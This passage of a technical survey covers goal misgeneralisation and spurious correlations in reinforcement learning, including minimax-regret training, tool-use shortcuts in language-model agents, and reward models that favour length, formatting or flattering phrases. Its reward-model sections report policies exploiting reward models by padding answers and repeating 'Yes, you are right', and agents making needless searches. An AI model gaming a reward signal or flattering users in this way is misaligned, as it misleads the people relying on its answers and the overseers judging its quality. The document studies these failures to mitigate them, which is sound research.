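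Another approach continues training on the new levels without their rewards. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that first trained with the coin on the right and then learned in levels where the coin had moved, and reports that it generalised to the intended goal. The equivalent in the driving example would be recordings of busy nights that nobody had scored.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

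An engineer may not know which levels expose a shortcut, and such levels may be rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies training in which an adversary selects the levels. The adversary makes training somewhat more complex, but the agent can keep its ordinary learning algorithm.

The method uses regret, the amount of reward a policy loses in a level compared with the best possible policy for that level:

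G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on those levels. The objective is to minimise the largest expected regret over all distributions of levels.

Choosing levels with the lowest reward, as in a robust MDP, could waste training on impossible levels. If a wall encloses the cheese, every policy earns 0, so the adversary would favour that level even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The agent's regret on that level is also 0, because the best possible policy does no better.

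The paper proves two results about approximate training, which finds a policy within ε of the best one. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

- Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. If the share α of levels that expose the proxy goal is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average pursues the proxy goal in deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels exposes the proxy at a possible cost greater than C, this policy falls short of the best return by more than βC.
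- Any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best return for every distribution over the same set of levels.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels and ε is 0.02. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, which is less than ε, so ordinary training may accept it. If the cheese is always elsewhere in deployment, the same policy earns nothing. An adversary that searched for high regret would choose the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, because the regret there is close to 1.

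The first result shows only that ordinary training may accept a bad policy, and doesn't show that it will find one. The second assumes that the agent can observe the level, so a single policy can reach zero regret on every level. When some information is hidden, the bound has to include the regret that no policy can avoid.

### How much variation the agents needed

The paper's experiments used three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels had more chests than keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key, but most test levels had more keys than chests.

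Domain randomisation with a fixed share of revealing levels failed in the corner and chest games until that share reached about 10 per cent, but 1 per cent was enough in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues' figure of 2 per cent therefore doesn't apply to every game.

The researchers compared this with two adversaries. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to them. In the corner game, both prevented misgeneralisation when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some versions did so with fewer.

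The main difficulty was measuring regret, which requires knowing the best possible return. A practical version of the measure used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. An idealised version solved each maze exactly with a graph algorithm. With the idealised version, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

With the practical version, which estimates regret from the agent's best recorded return, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the chest game. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the regret estimates there were too low and the adversary selected the wrong levels. The exact best return is unlikely to be available in a real task, so the idealised results show what better regret estimates could achieve rather than what engineers can expect now.

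When the share of revealing levels was zero, the standard adversaries had none to find. ACCEL could still prevent the failure if its edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Minimax regret can also stop an agent from improving when some regret is unavoidable, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose the agent can't see the cheese in some levels and must accept a regret of 0.5 there, but could reduce its regret from 0.3 to 0 in other levels. The adversary keeps choosing the levels with a regret of 0.5 because that is higher, so learning stagnates. Their refined method continues to improve performance in the other levels while keeping the worst-case bound.

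### Deciding what to vary

With domain randomisation, the designer has to know what to vary, but this takes less knowledge than specifying a causal graph. In a driving simulator, an engineer can vary brightness and traffic independently without knowing which of them matters. The simulator computes the outcomes, and the agent learns from the reward which feature to use. Independent variation also works for composition correlations such as the one in Door.

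Altering only a few episodes may be enough if the shortcut greatly reduces reward when it fails. With the earlier driving rewards, reversing the usual link in 1 per cent of episodes lowers the brightness policy's average by 0.55, or about 8 per cent, and leaves the traffic policy's average unchanged. With 0.1 per cent reversed, the drop is only 0.055, which could easily be too small to affect training.

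The designer still has to recognise that two features are separate. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. During training, the agent could earn the reward by seeking either yellow objects or lines, and an engineer who thought of the target as "the yellow line" would have had no reason to vary colour and shape separately. An adversary could expose this ambiguity without the designer identifying it first, but only if its levels can include yellow gems and red lines.

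Someone also has to specify the correct reward in the new situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes a reliable reward in the rare levels that expose a proxy goal. Such a reward is easy to provide when the goal is to reach a coin or a piece of cheese, but reward functions are often least reliable in unusual situations. If the reward is wrong there, training on more of these situations would teach the agent the designer's mistake.

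The evidence is stronger for changing the environment than for changing the training signal. CoinRun agents learn from images and face thousands of different levels, and several groups have studied how they fail when the coin moves. The advantage-function results come from three small gridworlds, with training runs of under five minutes on a laptop, and Suau draws no conclusions from them about more complex tasks. Still, an engineer can easily check whether removing advantage normalisation from PPO helps, because it requires changing only one setting.

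## Language-model agents and learned reward models

A language model can also be a reinforcement learning agent. The state is the text so far, including the user's question, and an action is the next piece of text the model writes. An agent with tools can also write a search query or a short program, and the system adds the result to the text. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely. The reward comes either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to score answers.

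Spurious correlations can lead a language-model agent to respond to an irrelevant feature of the question, and a reward model to favour an irrelevant feature of the answer.

### Unneeded searches

*Spurious Tool Use* tests the first possibility with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which typically call for a web search, and 500 mathematical questions, which typically call for a Python interpreter. In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question in one group and left the other group unchanged. For factual questions, the cue was a tag resembling a web-index label, a tag reading "reference", or an instruction on how to mark the final answer. None of these cues indicates whether a question requires a search.

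The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, generated eight responses to each question and used their average reward as the baseline for the advantage.

The researchers then gave the agent each mathematical test question twice, once with the cue and once without. Adding the cue was an intervention, so the difference in search rates measures the cue's effect. The mathematical training questions came from DeepMath, while GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems.

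| Cue in training | Test set | Search rate with / without cue (%) | Accuracy with / without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6 / 2.7 | 53.4 / 54.0 |
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1 / 0.9 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Answer instruction | DeepMath | 23.4 / 1.7 | 48.8 / 57.4 |
| Answer instruction | GSM8K | 9.5 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5 / 1.8 | 56.4 / 57.8 |
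| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3 / 1.2 | 86.4 / 89.2 |

The web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. In agents trained without cues, adding a cue never raised it by more than 1.8 points.

Evaluating only final answers could easily miss this shortcut. The web-index tag lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.4 points, because an agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The answer instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, but by only one point in the untrained model, so most of this loss seems to come from training.

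### When the shortcut forms

The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, attaching code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematical questions. These cues did not lead to a comparable rise in Python use on factual questions. According to the researchers, a shortcut formed only for search because that was the tool the agent had learned to use well. During the 30 training steps, its validation accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on mathematical ones.

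The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached the code-related cues to the factual questions, they raised the search rate on mathematical questions by at most 3.5 points. The task and tool were the same as before, so the mismatch between cue and tool seems to have weakened the effect.

The evidence about competence is less direct because it compares one task the agent learned with one it did not, and the tasks also differ in subject and tool. Training the agent until it improved at mathematics, then retesting the code-related cues, would separate the effect of competence from those of subject and tool. Each result also comes from a single training run.

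The researchers also attached the answer instruction to some mathematical questions. When 80 per cent of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70 per cent, the effect disappeared. The agent therefore needed counterexamples in somewhere between 20 and 30 per cent of the questions with the cue, far more than the 2 per cent that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. One likely reason is that a CoinRun agent loses its reward when it misses the coin, whereas a search agent often keeps its reward after a needless search.

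### A penalty for unnecessary tool calls

To make needless searches costly, the researchers changed the reward to

r = r_task − 0.5 × (number of tool calls judged unnecessary)

A correct answer earns 1 with no needless tool calls, 0.5 with one and 0 with two. A wrong answer with no needless calls also earns 0. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each call was necessary from the question, the type of tool and the text sent to the tool. Its instructions define a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without that tool.

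With this penalty, the search rate on mathematical questions was at most 0.3 per cent, with or without the cue. On GSM8K with the web-index tag, accuracy rose from 83.0 to 92.8 per cent. The method needs less specific knowledge than masking or randomising the cue, because the judge did not need information about which cue was misleading.

However, the paper reports the penalty's results only on mathematical questions. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same search rates on those questions. A test on factual questions would show whether the agent still searches when it needs to.

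The penalty also requires an extra model call to judge every tool call. Training generated 512 responses per step, or 15,360 over 30 steps, and each could contain several tool calls. The judge's mistakes also affect the reward. Suppose one search raises the chance of a correct answer from 25 to 55 per cent. If the judge wrongly rejects 60 per cent of such searches, the penalty of 0.5 reduces the expected reward for searching to 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.25, the same as for not searching. If the agent needs two searches to get the same improvement, an error rate of 30 per cent removes the advantage.

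The definition of necessity may cause some of these mistakes. A calculation that a strong model can do unaided may still be too hard for the 7-billion-parameter agent, so the penalty could discourage a tool the agent needs. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses counterfactual signals as an internal reward for causal coherence alongside accuracy.

### Reward models that favour length or format

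For many tasks, such as giving advice, no simple check can decide whether an answer is good. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers, record which one people prefer, and train a reward model r(x, y) to score answer y to question x. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. A language model then learns to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

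*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) found that the longer answer was preferred in around 60 per cent of its training pairs. If the share were 80 per cent, a reward model could predict 80 per cent of the preferences just by comparing lengths. Reward models can use bold type, bullet points and stock openings in the same way. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that language models exploit rewards that favour length by writing longer responses.

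This problem differs from the driving example, where the reward was correct but the policy relied on the wrong feature. If the reward model itself gives longer answers higher scores, more exploration won't stop the policy from padding its answers, because padded answers will keep scoring well.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can't separate quality from an irrelevant feature if the two are perfectly correlated.

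### Building counterfactual answer pairs

Counterfactual pairs separate the two by changing one attribute at a time. Suppose the question is how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the recorded answer is "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Two edits give different kinds of training pair:

- Changing "ten" to "two" makes the answer wrong but leaves its length and format almost unchanged. The label states that the original is better.
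- Putting the two instructions in a bulleted list changes only the format. The label is a tie.

The reward model learns from the first pair to respond to accuracy, a causal attribute, and from the second to ignore bullets. The tie label is right only if the question doesn't ask for a particular format. If the user had asked for a list, the bullets would be part of the answer's quality.

For a tie, the loss is

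−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference between the scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. If the bullets add 2 points, it is 1.13, so training reduces their effect.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this tie loss in a method called Crome. (The printed formula subtracts the tie loss from the total, which would push the scores apart, but the text makes clear that the aim is to bring them together.) A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists five attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible.

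Crome makes its tie pairs by attaching an unrelated question to two existing answers. For example, if two answers about eggs, one of them bulleted, are paired with a question about renewing a passport, both are useless, so a preference for the bulleted one can't reflect quality. Crome doesn't edit the format directly because the reward model may have learned to favour features nobody has identified.

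RRM, the earlier method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, creates new answer pairs without rewriting any text. It combines each question and its two answers with four answers to two other questions. This gives eight new pairs in which an answer to the question beats an unrelated one, and six in which two unrelated answers tie. Because unrelated answers can be long or short, length predicts the winning answer less reliably.

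A reward model trained on tie pairs with unrelated questions can still learn the shortcut of adding a point for bullets only when the answer fits the question. It would score every such tie correctly, because neither answer fits. The evidence on how much these pairs help is mixed. In Crome, every version with some form of tie pair outperformed the version without any. In RRM, removing the ties made almost no difference to the policy trained with the reward model.

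### Changing the loss instead of adding answers

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose causal reward regularisation, which groups recorded answers by a named feature, such as length, and penalises differences between the groups' score distributions. The differences are measured with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. A conditional version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. The method does not rewrite answers, because it is hard to produce the 50-word answer that would have existed in place of a 100-word one.

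Under the penalty's causal assumptions, a reward model that ignores length must give long and short answers the same distribution of scores, but matching distributions do not guarantee that it ignores length. A model could favour long answers in history and short ones in mathematics, and the overall distributions could still match. The penalty can also do harm when its assumptions fail. If longer answers are better on average, making the distributions equal lowers the scores of good long answers.

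DynaCF, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, changes how much each recorded pair counts. Fixed rules edit the preferred answer, for example by removing formatting, repeated sentences or flattering phrases. At each training step after a short warm-up, the current reward model scores the edited versions, and the algorithm computes

s = average change in the score margin + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

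weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 1.2 points. Its lead is 0.7 without bullets and 0.9 after shortening. The average change is 0.4, so the pair keeps a weight of 0.6. If shortening had reduced the lead to −0.1, the average change would be 0.9 and the weight would fall to the minimum of 0.1.

These weights work better when they are updated throughout training. With updating, the smaller of Liu, Miao and colleagues' two reward models scored 73.1 on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 69.0 with ordinary training. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, it scored 66.4. At that point, the model has not yet developed the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to detect.

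Like the reweighting of driving records, DynaCF can't supply missing examples. If the preferred answer were longer in every pair, the preference for length would remain.

### Assumptions, computation and scores

The table compares the four methods. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The first score in each result is for ordinary training.

| Method | Main assumption | Added work | Result |
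|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Answers to other questions are irrelevant to this one | Training pairs grow from 700,000 to 2.4 million | RewardBench 80.6 → 84.2 |
| Crome | A language model can identify the causal attributes and edit them separately | About 11 new pairs generated per original; final dataset 3.5 times as large | RewardBench 81.2 → 87.8 |
| Causal reward regularisation | Someone can name and measure the misleading feature | Comparison of score distributions between groups | Share of prompts with a stock phrase in every response 92.7% → 19.8% |
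| DynaCF | The rules change only the presentation | 12 to 13 per cent more computation | RewardBench 83.2 → 85.5 (4-billion-parameter model) |

The scores are not directly comparable because the papers used different models and training data. The fairest comparison is by Srivastava and colleagues, who trained Crome and RRM on the same preference data. With the model behind Crome's score in the table, RRM scored 82.5, which was 5.3 points below Crome. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, Crome's lead was only 2.0 points.

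Average scores also hide losses and remaining weaknesses. RRM raised the score on the harder chat questions from 51.5 to 65.6 but lowered the reasoning score from 94.6 to 90.6. DynaCF raised the smaller model's score on the hard part of RM-Bench from 41.3 to 50.0, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so it removed a harmful preference without making the model reliable on these questions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DynaCF gained only 0.6 points overall on RewardBench.

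### Does an edit change only what it should?

A rewriting model only approximates a true counterfactual. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites often change attributes other than the intended one, and cite earlier work on a method called RATE that found edits that added formality or removed web formatting. Some changes are hard to avoid because, for example, a clearer explanation may need an extra sentence.

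These side effects can recreate the original problem. If most improved answers are also longer, the reward model learns from the new pairs that longer answers are better. Crome tries to cancel this effect by also putting the same pairs under unrelated questions and labeling them as ties. RATE rewrites an answer twice, for example adding bullets and then removing them, so that both versions contain the rewriter's side effects.

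The quality of the rewriting model also affects the results. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, Crome still beat RRM on both benchmarks. But its lead on reWordBench, which tests whether harmless changes in wording affect a reward model, fell from 8.0 to 3.2 points.

DynaCF's rules are more predictable, and its checks reject edits that change too much. An edited mathematical answer must keep all its numbers and share at least 85 per cent of its words or symbols with the original. For ordinary conversation the overlap can be as low as 55 per cent, which could allow a shortened answer to lose useful information. Word overlap is a weak test of meaning. Removing "not" from "Do not mix bleach with ammonia" keeps five of the six words but makes the advice dangerous. DynaCF has no rule that deletes "not", but the overlap check alone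 wouldn't catch this.

Liu, Miao and colleagues got worse results when they also trained on the edited answers as if their labels were correct. The RM-Bench score fell from 73.1 to 71.8 with the larger of two weights on these pairs. Some edits may have changed the answers' quality, which would explain the drop, since a wrong label trains the reward model on a false preference, while a faulty probe only reduces the weight of one pair.

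### Does a better reward model produce a better policy?

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested this by training policies with direct preference optimization (DPO). A language model generated five answers to each question, the reward model selected the best and worst, and DPO trained the language model to prefer the best.

The next table compares the resulting policies. The win rates come from AlpacaEval-2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this judge's preference for long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations. ODIN is an earlier method that separates a reward model's score for quality from its score for length.

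| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM's improvement carried over to the policy, which wrote shorter answers and won more comparisons. The raw win rate rose by only 2.2 points, so most of the 19-point gain in the length-controlled rate depends on the correction for length. ODIN, which targets length alone, did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench.

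Srivastava and colleagues used a more limited test called best-of-N, in which a fixed language model generates N answers and the reward model selects one. With N = 32, GPT-4 judged Crome's selection better in 45 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's better in 22 per cent, and the rest were ties. On harmful requests, the selected answers became less safe as N rose from 2 to 32. The share of successful attacks increased from 32.8 to 42.1 per cent with the ordinary reward model and by a smaller amount, from 32.2 to 39.4 per cent, with Crome.

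Best-of-N selects only from answers that the original model writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model and can lead it to unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. Good best-of-N results therefore don't establish that a reward model is safe to train against. DynaCF did not test a policy, so its evidence is even more limited.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained policies with PPO and tested them for flattery. The phrase "Yes, you are right" appeared in the preferred answer in 80 per cent of the training pairs and in the rejected answer in the rest. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. Regularisation reduced this share to 62.6 per cent, and conditional regularisation reduced it to 19.8 per cent. But the user's suggested answer in these prompts was correct, so the test measures reliance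 on a stock phrase rather than willingness to agree with a false claim.

A second test used training reviews in which a topic, such as food, accompanied positive opinions. On restaurant reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias and greatly improved accuracy. On film reviews, it reduced the bias most, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 74 to 58 per cent, not far above random guessing. The unconditional version removed less of the bias, but its accuracy on those reviews reached 88 per cent.

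## Whether the causal knowledge is needed and can be had

Many of the methods so far rely on causal knowledge, such as a graph of the environment, a mask over the inputs or a list of the attributes that make an answer good. Yet CoinRun agents trained on varied levels learned to collect the coin without an explicit causal model. Whether a robust agent needs causal knowledge is therefore debatable, as is whether the available data could supply it.

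### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. In the paper's setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a reward. Local interventions change the environment. Each one replaces a variable's value with a function of that value alone, for example by setting it to a constant or adding a fixed amount. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with fixed probabilities. The agent knows which mixture is being applied and has to act well without further training.

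By the theorem, the agent's optimal policies for all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that directly or indirectly influences the reward, including variables the agent never observes.

The proof relies on finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose the car has to choose its speed before it observes the road, with the same rewards as before (10 or −100 for driving fast, 4 for driving slowly). Driving fast is then better only if the probability of heavy traffic is below 6/110, or about 5.5 per cent. The engineer darkens the sky in a share m of cases and clears the road in the rest. An optimal car drives fast when m is 0 and slows down once m passes 10.9 per cent. All the heavy traffic comes from the darkened cases, so the probability of heavy traffic after darkening the sky must be 5.5/10.9, or one half. If the change occurs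 at the same m when the engineer brightens the sky instead, the engineer can conclude from the car's decisions alone that brightness does not influence traffic.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent copes with every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require only part of the causal model.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single policy is best under every shift.
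- The decision does not affect the environment. This holds for prediction tasks but excludes ordinary MDPs, in which actions change the state.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the reward function.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of the rewards and never their average.

The second condition matters most for spurious correlations. If the car always observes the traffic accurately, the best policy is to drive slowly in traffic and fast on an empty road, however brightness and traffic are correlated. The theorem then does not apply, and the car needs no model of the daily cycle. It only has to respond to traffic instead of brightness. An agent can therefore stop relying on a spurious correlation with far less than a full causal model. It needs more when it has to work out the consequences of a change that it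 can't observe directly. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The doctor has to know how that treatment affects diseases and symptoms.

A causal model can be extracted even from an agent that is not optimal. If the agent's regret is small, the errors in the extracted probabilities grow in proportion to it, although the extracted graph may miss weak influences. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

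*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to tasks in which actions affect the environment, including tasks with hidden states. Ceriscioli and Mohan's shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm that extracts the causal model in such tasks. The algorithm needs the optimal policy for every shift and a fully known reward function. It does not recover the probabilities of the variables that the decision affects directly, which for the car would include its own speed.

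### New goals and new environments

An agent can also generalise by pursuing new goals in the same environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for this case. They consider a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and goals made up of as many as n steps, such as visiting one room and then another. The agent's chance of reaching any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

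√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that occurs half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.07 for goals of 100 steps. The method extracts the model by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, because its choice shows which is more likely to succeed. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

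They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

A transition model is enough for new goals but may not be enough for new environments. Suppose a machine has two warning lights, A and B. At every step each is lit half the time, and they match 90 per cent of the time. Three causal models fit these figures equally well:

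| Causal model | Chance that B is lit in normal operation | Chance that B is lit after an engineer switches A on |
|---|---|---|
| A triggers B | 50% | 90% |
| B triggers A | 50% | 50% |
| A hidden fault triggers both | 50% | 50% |

An agent that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal in normal operation, whichever model is true, but it can't predict what happens once an engineer rewires light A. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because the agent must know how variables influence each other within a time step. Good performance on many tasks in the nominal environment is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a shifted one.

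Later work has relaxed the assumptions about the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not observe the whole state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the assumption that the agent receives a label for its task or environment. Without the label, any knowledge of the environment has to be in the agent's memory of its own trajectory.

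### What the theorems leave open

These results show that someone could compute a model from the agent's policy. They do not require the agent to contain a graph, a mask or a separate world model. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. An ordinary neural network trained by domain randomisation could satisfy the theorems as well as one with a causal graph inside it.

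The theorems also don't show that any particular training method will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent can't learn one that its training data don't identify. They illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a label from features. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the classifier has to adapt to a new environment differently than if the features cause the label. Records of features and labels from one environment don't generally reveal the direction of causation. Unlabelled features from the new environment can help in principle, because a change in the label's frequency changes the features only if the label causes them.

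The result therefore gives limited support to each side of the dispute. An agent that copes with a wide enough range of shifts must have acquired causal information, even if its learning algorithm is simple. But that information can come from varied training environments just as well as from a causal learning method, and an agent needs much less of it to be protected against one known shortcut.

### What observations and actions can identify

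More records of the two lights would not reveal which causal model is true, because all three models predict the same records. An engineer can tell the first model from the other two by switching on light A and looking at light B. The engineer then has to switch light B to tell the other two apart.

The order of events can supply some of the missing information. CDL, for example, assumes that every influence takes at least one time step. That assumption fails for the two lights if one triggers the other faster than the agent takes its readings.

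An agent can't always run such experiments, because it can intervene only on the variables it controls. The car controls neither the light nor the traffic, so someone has to supply other data or an assumption, such as the sparsity penalty in Ding and colleagues' method.

Even data from before and after a shift may not identify what changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, give the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads 75 per cent of the time. One change that would produce this leaves every head alone and turns half of the tails into heads. Another turns half of the heads into tails and every tail into heads. If the coin had originally always landed heads, the first change would leave it at 100 per cent heads and the second would reduce it to 50 per cent. The difference therefore matters once another part of the environment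 alters the coin's original odds.

Ceriscioli and Mohan propose that the agent keep a probability for each combination of hidden state and possible shift, and update them after every observation. They prove that the value function still has the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms for hidden states rely on. However, the agent needs the causal model and a list of possible shifts from the start. A car with this planner could recognise a festival only if someone had put festivals on the list.

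### Why counterfactuals are not unique

Knowing the graph and all the transition probabilities is still not enough to answer every counterfactual question. Suppose actions a and b each succeed half the time. Two SCMs can both describe this, with a hidden coin toss as the noise:

| Coin | First SCM: a | First SCM: b | Second SCM: a | Second SCM: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
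| Tails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The agent tries a and fails, so the coin landed tails. Had the agent tried b instead, it would certainly have failed in the first SCM and certainly have succeeded in the second. No experiment can tell the two SCMs apart, because the agent can take only one action for each toss and each action succeeds half the time in both SCMs.

Assumptions can remove the ambiguity. For example, assuming that the same tosses favour success under both actions leaves only the first SCM. Lu and colleagues' requirement that the next state rises or falls steadily with the noise serves a similar purpose, but the recorded data can't confirm it. The ambiguity does less harm when the counterfactuals are used only to estimate an average, because any SCM with the right transition probabilities gives REINFORCE Look Back the correct gradient on average. It matters when someone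 asks whether a different treatment would have saved a particular patient.

### Counterfactuals that hold across many models

An engineer can compute the range of answers that many SCMs allow, rather than choosing one SCM. Suppose the recorded action had an 80 per cent chance of leading to the state that followed, another action would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to state s′, and the two actions can't lead to any of the same states. The counterfactual probability of s′ then rises with the overlap between the noise that would lead to s′ and the noise that produces the recorded state. The probability of that overlap is at least 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 0.5. Dividing by 0.8, the probability of the recorded state, gives a counterfactual probability between 0.375 and 0.625.

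*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends such calculations to cases where the transition probabilities are also uncertain because they are estimated from limited data. A direct search over SCMs would have to consider every function that assigns a next state to each state and action. With 10 states and four actions, there are 10⁴⁰ such functions. The paper's formulas give the bounds without this search.

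The method works as follows:

1. It estimates an interval for each transition probability from recorded trajectories. All the intervals together contain the true values with a chosen confidence, such as 90 per cent.
2. For each step of an observed trajectory, it computes bounds on the counterfactual probabilities.
3. It searches for the policy with the highest worst-case reward within those bounds, while limiting how many recorded actions the policy may change.
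4. It reports the smallest number of changes that guarantees the desired expected reward.

In one trajectory through a gridworld, changing one action kept most counterfactual paths out of a fire, but none of them reached the goal. With two actions changed, over 60 per cent reached the goal.

The bounds from Lally and colleagues cover only SCMs that satisfy two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, which means that an outcome can change only if some other outcome has become more likely relative to it. The second is counterfactual monotonicity, which means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case. In the example with actions a and b, success is no more likely relative to failure under b than under a, so stability implies that b would also have failed, and the second SCM is excluded by assumption. Without the two assumptions, the bounds often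 run from 0 to 1 and are useless over many steps.

More data can remove only part of the remaining uncertainty. In a gridworld where the true value of a policy was 333, 10,000 simulated trajectories gave average bounds of 183 and 398, and a million gave 241 and 389. Even with the exact transition probabilities, the bounds were 249 and 387. The gap between those two bounds comes entirely from not knowing the structural causal model (SCM).

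The next table compares policies by their average worst-case value over the permitted SCMs. The first column of results uses the exact transition probabilities, and the other two use 100,000 trajectories. The Gumbel-max model is an SCM that many earlier studies assume.

| Environment | Exact probabilities | Lally and colleagues' bounds | Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, less random | 283 ± 104 | 283 ± 104 | 227 ± 233 |
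| GridWorld, more random | −21.1 ± 138 | −21.9 ± 139 | −56.6 ± 165 |
| Frozen Lake | 34.7 ± 18.5 | 34.6 ± 18.5 | −4.8 ± 49.5 |
| Aircraft | −11.1 ± 326 | −24.6 ± 344 | −78.3 ± 408 |

Having to estimate the probabilities made the robust policies only slightly worse. The comparison favours the robust policies because they optimise the worst-case value that the test measures, while the Gumbel-max policies do not. It still shows how much the results can depend on an SCM that no data can confirm.

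### Bounds for records with hidden confounders

Bounds are also useful when an agent learns from someone else's records and a hidden variable influenced the recorded choices. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator took action a in 70 per cent of its visits to a state, earning an average reward of 0.8 when it did. The learner wants to know the average reward it would earn by always taking a in that state.

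For the recorded 70 per cent, the answer is 0.8. For the other 30 per cent, the demonstrator did something else, perhaps for a reason the learner can't observe, so the reward for a could be anything from 0 to 1. The causal mean therefore lies between

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

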